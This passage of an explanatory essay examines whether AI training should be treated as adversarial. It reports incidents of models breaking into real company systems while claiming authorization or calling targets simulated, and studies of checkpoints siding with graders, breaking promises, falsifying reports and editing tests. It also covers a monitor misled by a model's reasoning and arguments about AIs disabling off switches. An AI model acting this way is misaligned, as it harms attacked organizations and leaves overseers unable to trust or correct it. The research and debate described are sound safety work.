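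A model with a hostile aim would probably keep attacking after it had the flag, or choose the more damaging of two equally good routes to it. None of the four assessments reports anything like this, and several results are evidence against such an aim. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of replays, but in only 23% when a notice on the company's system prohibited access, and in none after a direct instruction from the operator. Someone intent on damage would have little reason to obey such a notice, although they might if they feared punishment.

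But the definition also covers an agent that aims to defeat someone, and that part is harder to dismiss. The agent seeking the flag needs access to the server, so it intends to get past the server's defences. A burglar who wants only the jewellery is still the owner's adversary. Whether the same is true of a model depends on what it believed it was doing. If it believed it had permission to break in, like someone picking a lock at a locksmith's invitation, it was not trying to defeat anyone.

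Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real, but wrote in 75% of its answers that it had authorization. When the investigators asked who had given it, the model answered every time that it had none. Mythos 5 is the most troubling case, because stronger evidence of a real network changed what it wrote but not what it did. Still, both models mostly held back when the facts were unmistakable. This pattern fits a failure to check the target better than it fits a deliberate break-in.

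### How much behaviour can show

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn against reading intentions into what models do. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers do not want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. In their view, the ape researchers attributed human traits too freely, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They see the same weaknesses in some scheming research.

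Anthropic's change of mind supports this warning. When a model calls the internet a simulation in a transcript, it can look like an honest mistake or an excuse, and in July the company assumed it was a mistake without testing that. Asking the model did not settle which it was, because its answer varied with small changes in the wording of the question.

The best reply is that the later experiments compare runs that differ in one respect, such as a notice prohibiting access, and count what the model does, so they don't depend on anecdotes. Someone who objects to the word "reckless" can say instead that evidence of a real target hardly changed how often the model attacked. That result is enough to predict behaviour and choose a remedy, even if nobody knows whether the model believes anything.

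The reply has limits. The investigators used language models to classify most of the outputs. They also restarted runs partway through, so a model may have continued harmful behaviour because it was already in the transcript. Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal activity gave only weak hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express.

### Training a model to aim at its grader

None of these experiments shows where a model's aims come from. CycleGAN got past its discriminators without representing them, but a language model can represent the process that scores it. It may learn to pursue a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else.

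Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward seeking at Apollo Research and OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Reward seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims for the grader's approval and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

The researchers change what the model believes about the grader. They train one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then write code. If each copy uses the marks it thinks the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

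The documents have to describe a conflict between the parties' preferences. In early trials, the team gave the models only one party's preference, and the models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing. A model that adopts the grader's style might then be trying to please its users. The team also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or recognize a test.

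To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. But on three other sets of tasks, it indicated that the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to how weakly that model had learned its role.

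They then applied the method to four checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not just become more responsive to documents in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

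In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

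In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high under one belief as under the other for the late checkpoint, but only about twice as high for the early one. The late checkpoint already broke the promise at a rate close to 87% before it had seen any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep promises, rather than the documents teaching it to break them. The researchers found a similar contrast in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify a report.

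They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained in a setting where the models learned to cheat by editing the tests that checked their code. On short programming tasks, the average difference in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for one of them, compared with 33 for the same model without this training. For the other model, the difference was 15 points with the training and 2 without it.

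This is good evidence that a search can produce a system that aims at its evaluator, even though the search contains no representation of one. However, the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short, simple tasks. The invented documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs, and the models did not always recall them. If the method finds nothing in a new model, the documents may have failed to change its beliefs. More capable models may also notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

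Aiming at a grader is different from hostility to people. The late checkpoint usually kept its promise when it thought honesty would score well, whereas a model that wanted to hurt its supervisor would not base that choice on what the grader rewards. In Ward and colleagues' terms, the score explains the choice, and the supervisor's disappointment is a side effect. But the model can also mislead the supervisor as a means to the score, and then it does aim to defeat someone in a limited sense, as the burglar does.

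The measurement also can't show why a model pursues a high score. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values the grader's approval in itself from one that seeks approval to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding changes to its weights. Both would follow the grader in these experiments, but only the second would have a reason to stop once the grader had no power over it. The second model would be an adversary in the full sense if its other goal were harmful to people, but these results don't show that the o3 checkpoints were like that.

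Learning to exploit a grader may make break-ins more likely. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face and ran nine models in it. Its eight production models never carried out the attack, but the ninth, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to exploit faulty tests, did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic suspects that this kind of training explains much of the difference between its models but has not confirmed it.

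### What followed from the verdict

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its own incidents, and it tightened its test environments. But it had also found faults in the models, so it had to change how it trained them too. Isolation would have been enough if the incidents had been purely operational failures. McKerchar took roughly that view of the OpenAI case in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, calling the case more a story about containment than about an attacker.

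Anthropic's main remedy is training on tasks that are impossible for a legitimate reason, where the model can earn a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now calls that a mistake. It compared the finished model with another version trained from the same midpoint in training on more of these tasks. On a scale from 1 (least biased reasoning) to 10 (most biased), the other version averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1. In a simulated exercise designed to provoke harmful behaviour, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

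The bias also affected monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When the investigators removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A monitor that relies on a model's explanations can therefore fail even if the model is not trying to deceive it.

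Anthropic described the incidents and gave an explanation for them in July. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributed them to both poor operational security and faults in the models. Anthropic withdrew the July explanation in its September assessment and released the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis.

European regulators have mostly asked about the companies' precautions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August. According to Constantin, OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered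 security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected organizations in the EU.

A company can fail on all these points even if none of its models had a hostile aim, just as a carmaker can be liable for a polluting engine that nobody meant to build. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. The main legal obstacle is that the EU's AI Act exempts research. Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover the incidents because they happened during tests, but people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents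 could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

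## The argument over whether training an AI calls for assuming an adversary

If training can produce a model that attacks systems its developers never meant it to attack, perhaps developers should plan for training the way security engineers plan for an intruder. Researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, were arguing about this long before the break-ins of 2026.

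### Optimization without an enemy

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) argues for planning as if there were an adversary. It is a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. One character, a security professional called Coral, imagines a program that reads one kilobyte of input. Of about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, 10¹⁰⁰ make the program misbehave. A random input has a 10⁻²³⁰⁰ chance of being one of these, so testing a billion random inputs per second would not find one before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program might still find one. Coral adds that the adversary matters less than the optimization, because any "systematic, nonrandom forces" that select for particular outcomes can push a system into states its programmers never imagined.

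The arithmetic doesn't quite support that last step. The attacker succeeds by looking for misbehaviour. A search for something else will favour misbehaving inputs only if they also score well and the search can reach them. Best-of-n can't get far, because it multiplies the probability of a fault by at most n, so even 10²⁰ candidates would leave Coral's probability at 10⁻²²⁸⁰. Gradient methods can go much further, because they follow a slope to inputs that random sampling would never reach, as the attacks on image classifiers did.

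Garrabrant (2018), in *Optimization Amplifies*, argues that optimization of any kind, adversarial or not, drastically changes small probabilities and errors. One example concerns a tiny error in the target. Draw n random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one farthest from 0.499. Only numbers above 0.998 are farther from the target than 0 is. If the draw includes one of these, the winner is close to 1. If it doesn't, the winner is equally likely to come from either side. The winner therefore lies above the target with probability

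1 − 0.998ⁿ/2,

which is 51% for 10 draws, 93% for 1,000 and practically 100% for a million. If the target is 0.501 instead, the same percentages apply to the low side. With 10 draws, hardly anyone would notice which target was in use. With a million, a difference of 0.002 decides whether the result is near 1 or near 0. Garrabrant concludes that under strong optimization people need a mathematician's precision just to be roughly right, though not certainty that an AI is safe.

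Garrabrant opens with a puzzle that arguably supports the opposite view. The number 82,000 consists only of 0s and 1s when written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5. Nobody had found a number above 1 that does so in all of bases 2 through 6, and a rough probability estimate suggests that none exists. Garrabrant would rather stake the world on that estimate than accept a 1% chance of disaster. A commenter pointed out that no amount of intelligence can produce a number that doesn't exist, so some unproved assumptions are safe no matter how strong the optimization is.

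Yudkowsky's and Garrabrant's advice, like Wald's minimax rule, is a response to ignorance rather than hostility, so neither of them needs to call training an adversary under any of the three definitions. The search has no hostile aim, need not pick the worst outcome, and may find exactly what the developers wanted.

### Attackers adapt and gradient descent does not

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 5%, rejected this advice in 2023. Pope's main point was that attackers adapt. If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers soon find out what the other 1% have in common and use only those. But if an alignment technique gives an AI good values 99% of the time, gradient descent will not adapt to defeat the technique. A misaligned AI might well plot against its developers, but only once it exists, so it cannot sabotage the work meant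 to keep it from being created.

This is right about gradient descent, but developers also choose among its results. Suppose they train 100 models, each with a 1% chance of bad values, and release the one with the best benchmark score. If values have no effect on the score, the risk is still 1%. If models with bad values always score higher, the risk is the chance that at least one of the 100 has them, or about 63%. Companies do select among models this way, as Meta did with its variants on Chatbot Arena. Pope's 99% holds only if the selection doesn't favour models with bad values.

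Pope accepted that a deployed model faces real adversaries among its users, but wrote that ChatGPT does not steer ordinary conversations towards inputs that would make it break its own rules. Good character does not require withstanding every input either. Enough pain or exhaustion could make any decent person behave badly, and decent people try to avoid such situations. Pope would likewise judge an AI by whether it moves towards or away from inputs that would corrupt its values. This amounts to rejecting the minimax rule for values, since a guarantee for every possible input covers many that the system would avoid.

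A commenter on LessWrong objected that developers are trying to create intelligence, so the danger comes from inside the system. In the commenter's view, computer security differs from ordinary software engineering because the system is "thinking back". Pope answered that the laws governing training are not thinking back, but that a misaligned AI would be, and security thinking would then be appropriate. The commenter agreed, and also accepted that training is not trying to trick anyone.

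They still disagreed about how often training goes wrong. The commenter described training as a search through possible programs for one that does well on a given objective and data set. An aligned AI, the commenter thought, is a narrow target that most combinations of objective and data would miss. On this view, developers need security thinking when they choose the combination, before there is anything to defend against. Pope thought researchers had already made enormous progress on stopping AI from gaming its objective, mostly by first training models on large amounts of text. In Pope's example, a language model first trained on little text learned superficial shortcuts from a small set of grammar exercises, while one first trained on more text tended to learn the real linguistic rule.

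That example is encouraging, but it is limited to a case where linguists know the right rule and can check whether a model learned it. The o3 experiments suggest the opposite, since later checkpoints favored the grader more, although that run included no safety training.

In an earlier discussion, a researcher who was fairly optimistic about alignment took a position between the two, arguing that developers need very low failure rates even without an adversary. A random fault in training isn't aimed at gaps in the tests, but if the tests miss it and the result is a capable misaligned AI, that AI may resist correction.

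Pope and the commenter are using something like the intentional definition when they agree that training is not an adversary and a misaligned AI is. Under the functional definition, an unsafe model that developers keep because it passes their safety tests is already an adversary, even if it never forms a plan. So "wait until a misaligned AI exists" is hard advice to follow, because such a model looks like a success.

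### Would you want it weaker?

A short LessWrong post from 2023 and a longer one from 2024, *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, try to explain how training can be adversarial without an enemy. Both start from the observation that nobody can force a true assumption to become false, so developers are in danger only if some of their assumptions are already false. But a superintelligence, an AI that is better at learning than people are, is built to find out what is true. If a safety assumption is false, the AI may learn this or something that follows from it, and the developers would then prefer an AI that was worse at learning.

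This suggests a fourth definition. A situation is adversarial if you would want the system to be less capable when one of your safety assumptions is false. If L(c) is the expected harm from a system of capability c when the assumption is false, the situation is adversarial wherever L rises with c.

In the 2024 post's hypothetical example, developers reward an AI programmer for good code and penalize every security flaw they notice, assuming they will notice the flaws. If the AI writes a flaw they can't detect, it earns the full reward, and training reinforces writing undetectable flaws. A less skilled programmer would write flaws that reviewers could catch. In the 2023 post, developers remove harmful material from the training data, but a good enough learner could use the remaining data to infer what was removed.

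The new definition applies to situations rather than things, and a situation can become adversarial as the search grows. An owner who wrongly takes a reward model's score at face value still benefits from a larger search when the errors are independent and normal, so that case is not adversarial. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, more search helped up to a peak and then did harm, so the same language model and reward model went from a non-adversarial situation to an adversarial one. None of the three earlier definitions directly captures this change.

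A commenter objected that false assumptions can do harm even in systems that don't learn. A nuclear reactor or an aircraft control system built on a false assumption can fail disastrously although it understands nothing. An intelligent system could also realize that an assumption was going to fail and do nothing about it. The post's author replied that the post was about assumptions regarding the learning system itself, for instance that a model trained only to predict text will not learn to plan far ahead.

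The reply deals with the reactor but leaves "capable" ambiguous. If it means powerful in any way, the definition covers a lorry with faulty brakes, since its driver would want a weaker engine. If it means good at learning, the definition excludes the lorry, but extra capability sometimes helps, as when an autopilot saves the aircraft by working out that a sensor is wrong. A false assumption and a good learner are therefore not enough to make a situation adversarial. The learner must also use what it learns in a way its developers would not want, and Pope and the commenter could not agree on how likely that is.

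### Beetles selected for small groups

The 2024 post's main example from nature is an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade. According to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014), Wade bred groups of flour beetles and repeatedly favoured the largest groups in one treatment and the smallest in another. After nine rounds of selection, the groups selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20.

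Yudkowsky had used the experiment in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, an essay about the old idea that selection between groups could lead animals to limit their own breeding. According to the essay, adult beetles took to eating eggs and larvae instead of restraining themselves. Goldsby and colleagues also report more cannibalism where selection favoured small groups. Eating the young helps a beetle compete within its group. It also normally shrinks the group, which is a handicap when selection favours large groups and an advantage when it favours small ones.

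But in Wade's own description, which the 2024 post quotes, only some of the populations selected for small size were more cannibalistic than the controls. Others developed more slowly or had fewer offspring, since "there are many ways to achieve low population size". Having fewer offspring is close to the restraint that was missing in the essay's account, although nothing suggests that the beetles were limiting their offspring for the sake of the group.

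A group that laid 25 eggs and lost 5 would have the same count of 20 adults as a group that laid 100 and ate 80. If the experimenter wanted only small groups, U and V were the same and the experiment succeeded, but if the experimenter wanted restraint, the cannibals scored well without it.

In that second case, the cannibalism meets the functional definition to the extent that it spread because it kept groups small, though it may also have spread because it helped the cannibals themselves. There was no adversary under the intentional definition, because a gene pool has no aims. The game-theoretic definition probably doesn't fit either, because a process that picked the worst result would be unlikely to lower fertility in some populations and increase cannibalism in others.

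Under the fourth definition, the answer depends on the population. An experimenter who had wrongly assumed that small groups meant restraint would regret every extra round of selection in a population that was becoming cannibalistic, but not in one that was laying fewer eggs. The experiment is good evidence that a search with no enemy can satisfy a measure in unwelcome ways. It is weaker evidence that such a search usually does so, because cannibalism was only one of several ways to satisfy the measure.

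### Designs that avoid the contest

MIRI's dialogue recommends removing assumptions instead of defending them. A programmer with what Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia hides and encrypts the file of users' passwords, then hides the key somewhere else. But the computer can still decrypt the file, so an attacker may find a way to make it do so. Adding more hidden keys helps little, because an attacker who finds two has probably found a way around the whole filing system. The better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can use to check a password but can't reverse. The passwords then stay secret even if someone reads the file.

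Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to an AI that might improve overnight. Developers could make the system suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, instead of guessing how fast it could improve. More generally, developers should never run a search that will hurt them if it finds something, even if they expect it to find nothing.

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* turns this into a design rule that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its human operators should never come into conflict. If the AI has an off switch, developers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard it. They should still keep an unfinished AI off the internet, but as a safeguard against a failure they don't plan to have, just as engineers build a concrete shell around a reactor in case the core melts down.

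Pope's goal is nearly the same, since Pope also wants methods that do not create hostile intelligences. *AI safety mindset* likewise describes the task as configuring a smarter-than-human AI so that it isn't adversarial. So the people who recommend security thinking want to avoid a fight with a superintelligence, not win one. They expect avoiding it to be extremely hard, while Pope expects it to be much easier.

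Arbital illustrates the difficulty with the example of an AI that has to fetch coffee. If operators press the off switch in one case out of ten, a plan that disables the switch raises the chance of success from 90% to as much as 100%. The AI doesn't need to dislike its operators to find that plan. If developers make the AI value having an off switch, it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the switch. If it also wants the switch pressed whenever the operators want to press it, it has a reason to influence what they want. If it must shut down when they press the switch, it may first build a second system to get the coffee. An AI that never thought about the switch would avoid these problems, but a good model of the world tends to include the switch. Arbital therefore calls implementing the principle a major open problem.

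The principle is also hard to apply to a blind search. Best-of-n doesn't search for ways to hurt anyone, so on one reading it complies. But it always returns the top-scoring answer, and if that answer is harmful, developers have run the kind of search Yudkowsky warns against. They can't tell in advance whether they are complying unless they know what the top-scoring answer will be.

### Caring about diamonds or about the grade

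In 2022, Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, applied the non-adversarial principle to a common proposal. An actor proposes plans, a grader predicts how many diamonds each would produce, and developers train the actor to seek the highest grade. Turner argued that if this training succeeds, the actor will optimize for grades rather than diamonds. It will look for plans that the grader overrates, so developers will have built one part that searches for ways to exploit another's errors.

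Turner illustrates this with two imaginary children. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard, and the other wants to work hard. At first they behave alike. As the first child learns more about his mother, he discovers that she rates him higher when he is near a gym teacher she likes, and his behaviour drifts away from hard work. The second child has no reason to look for such tricks.

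Turner objected to agents whose only goal is a high grade, and to agents that take the maximum over every possible plan. Under the intentional definition, such an agent comes close to being its grader's adversary by design, unlike one that merely uses a grade to help it choose. Turner did not object to using rewards in training, since a reward can shape what an agent cares about without the agent caring about the reward. Nor did Turner object to weighing a few plans and choosing the most promising, which people do all the time.

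In one of several objections, a reader asked how developers are supposed to produce the second child. Turner admitted to having no perfect method, but suggested rewarding the child for working hard and explaining why. Turner also argued that such minds are possible because people who care about hard work exist. Their existence shows that the goal is attainable, but not that training will reach it, and the o3 results are a reason to doubt that it will.

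Another reader doubted that a limited search would be safe, because people consider only a few plans at a time and still talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies. Turner attributed most such cases to deliberate persuasion by others, while the reader thought that many came from sincere attempts to answer hard questions. Historical evidence could in principle settle this, but neither side offered more than a few examples.

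A third objection was that if an AI that maximizes over all plans is more effective, careful developers will lose to careless ones. Turner replied that such an AI would be less effective, because it would waste effort defending its grader against its own search. Another critic was willing to give up such searches if planning turned out not to be useful. If planning was useful, the critic expected that developers would have to find a way to get its benefits safely.

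Some readers suggested drawing plans from a model of sensible plans, with more weight on those with high grades, instead of taking the maximum. In the usual version, as in Khalaf and colleagues' softer rule for reward models, a plan's probability is proportional to p·e^(λU), where p is its probability under the model and U is its grade. Suppose nearly all plans have a grade of 5, while a strange plan that fools the grader has a grade of 10 and a p of one in a billion. Taking the maximum always selects the strange plan. With λ = 1, the softer rule selects it about once in 7 million draws, but with λ = 5, it does so about 99% of the time. The softer rule therefore offers some protection, but this weakens quickly as developers raise λ to get higher grades.

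The sharpest disagreement was about whether an agent would exploit flaws in its own values. Suppose training has taught an agent to value diamonds, but its concept of a diamond has a loophole that includes an easy-to-make fake. One side argued that the agent would search for the plan that its values rate highest, and so would find the fake. The other side replied that the agent could do this but had no particular reason to, because in training it had been rewarded for thinking about geology and mining, not about loopholes in its own concepts. The first side answered that a new environment might expose loopholes that training had not, and that a plan to make the fake would look to the agent like any other good plan.

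### Which disagreements are about words

Whether gradient descent is an adversary depends mostly on what "adversary" means. Yudkowsky says the adversary isn't the important part, Pope says there isn't one, and they agree that gradient descent has no plans. The phrase "security mindset" has caused a similar misunderstanding. Pope took it to mean that intuitions from computer security are a good guide to alignment research, and objected that machine learning is too strange for those intuitions to apply. Yudkowsky uses it mainly for the habit of asking which assumptions a system's safety depends on, which someone could adopt without using computer security as a guide to alignment.

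How often a search reaches harmful errors is an empirical question, and the answer varies. Search against reward models did harm in some experiments but rarely on tasks with checkable answers, and shared test sets stayed much more reliable than the worst case allowed. These results support Pope's view that worst-case analysis can predict poorly. But they come from searches whose results people could check, while the 2024 post is about systems whose work nobody can check, so any harmful errors would also go uncounted.

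Evidence about how often a technique fails can't by itself establish how much failure developers can tolerate. If people can find and correct a misaligned model, a technique that works 99% of the time is excellent. If the first serious failure is permanent, 100 independent uses of the same technique carry a 63% risk of disaster, even though nothing has selected for failure. Someone who shares Pope's view of gradient descent could therefore still want much stronger guarantees.
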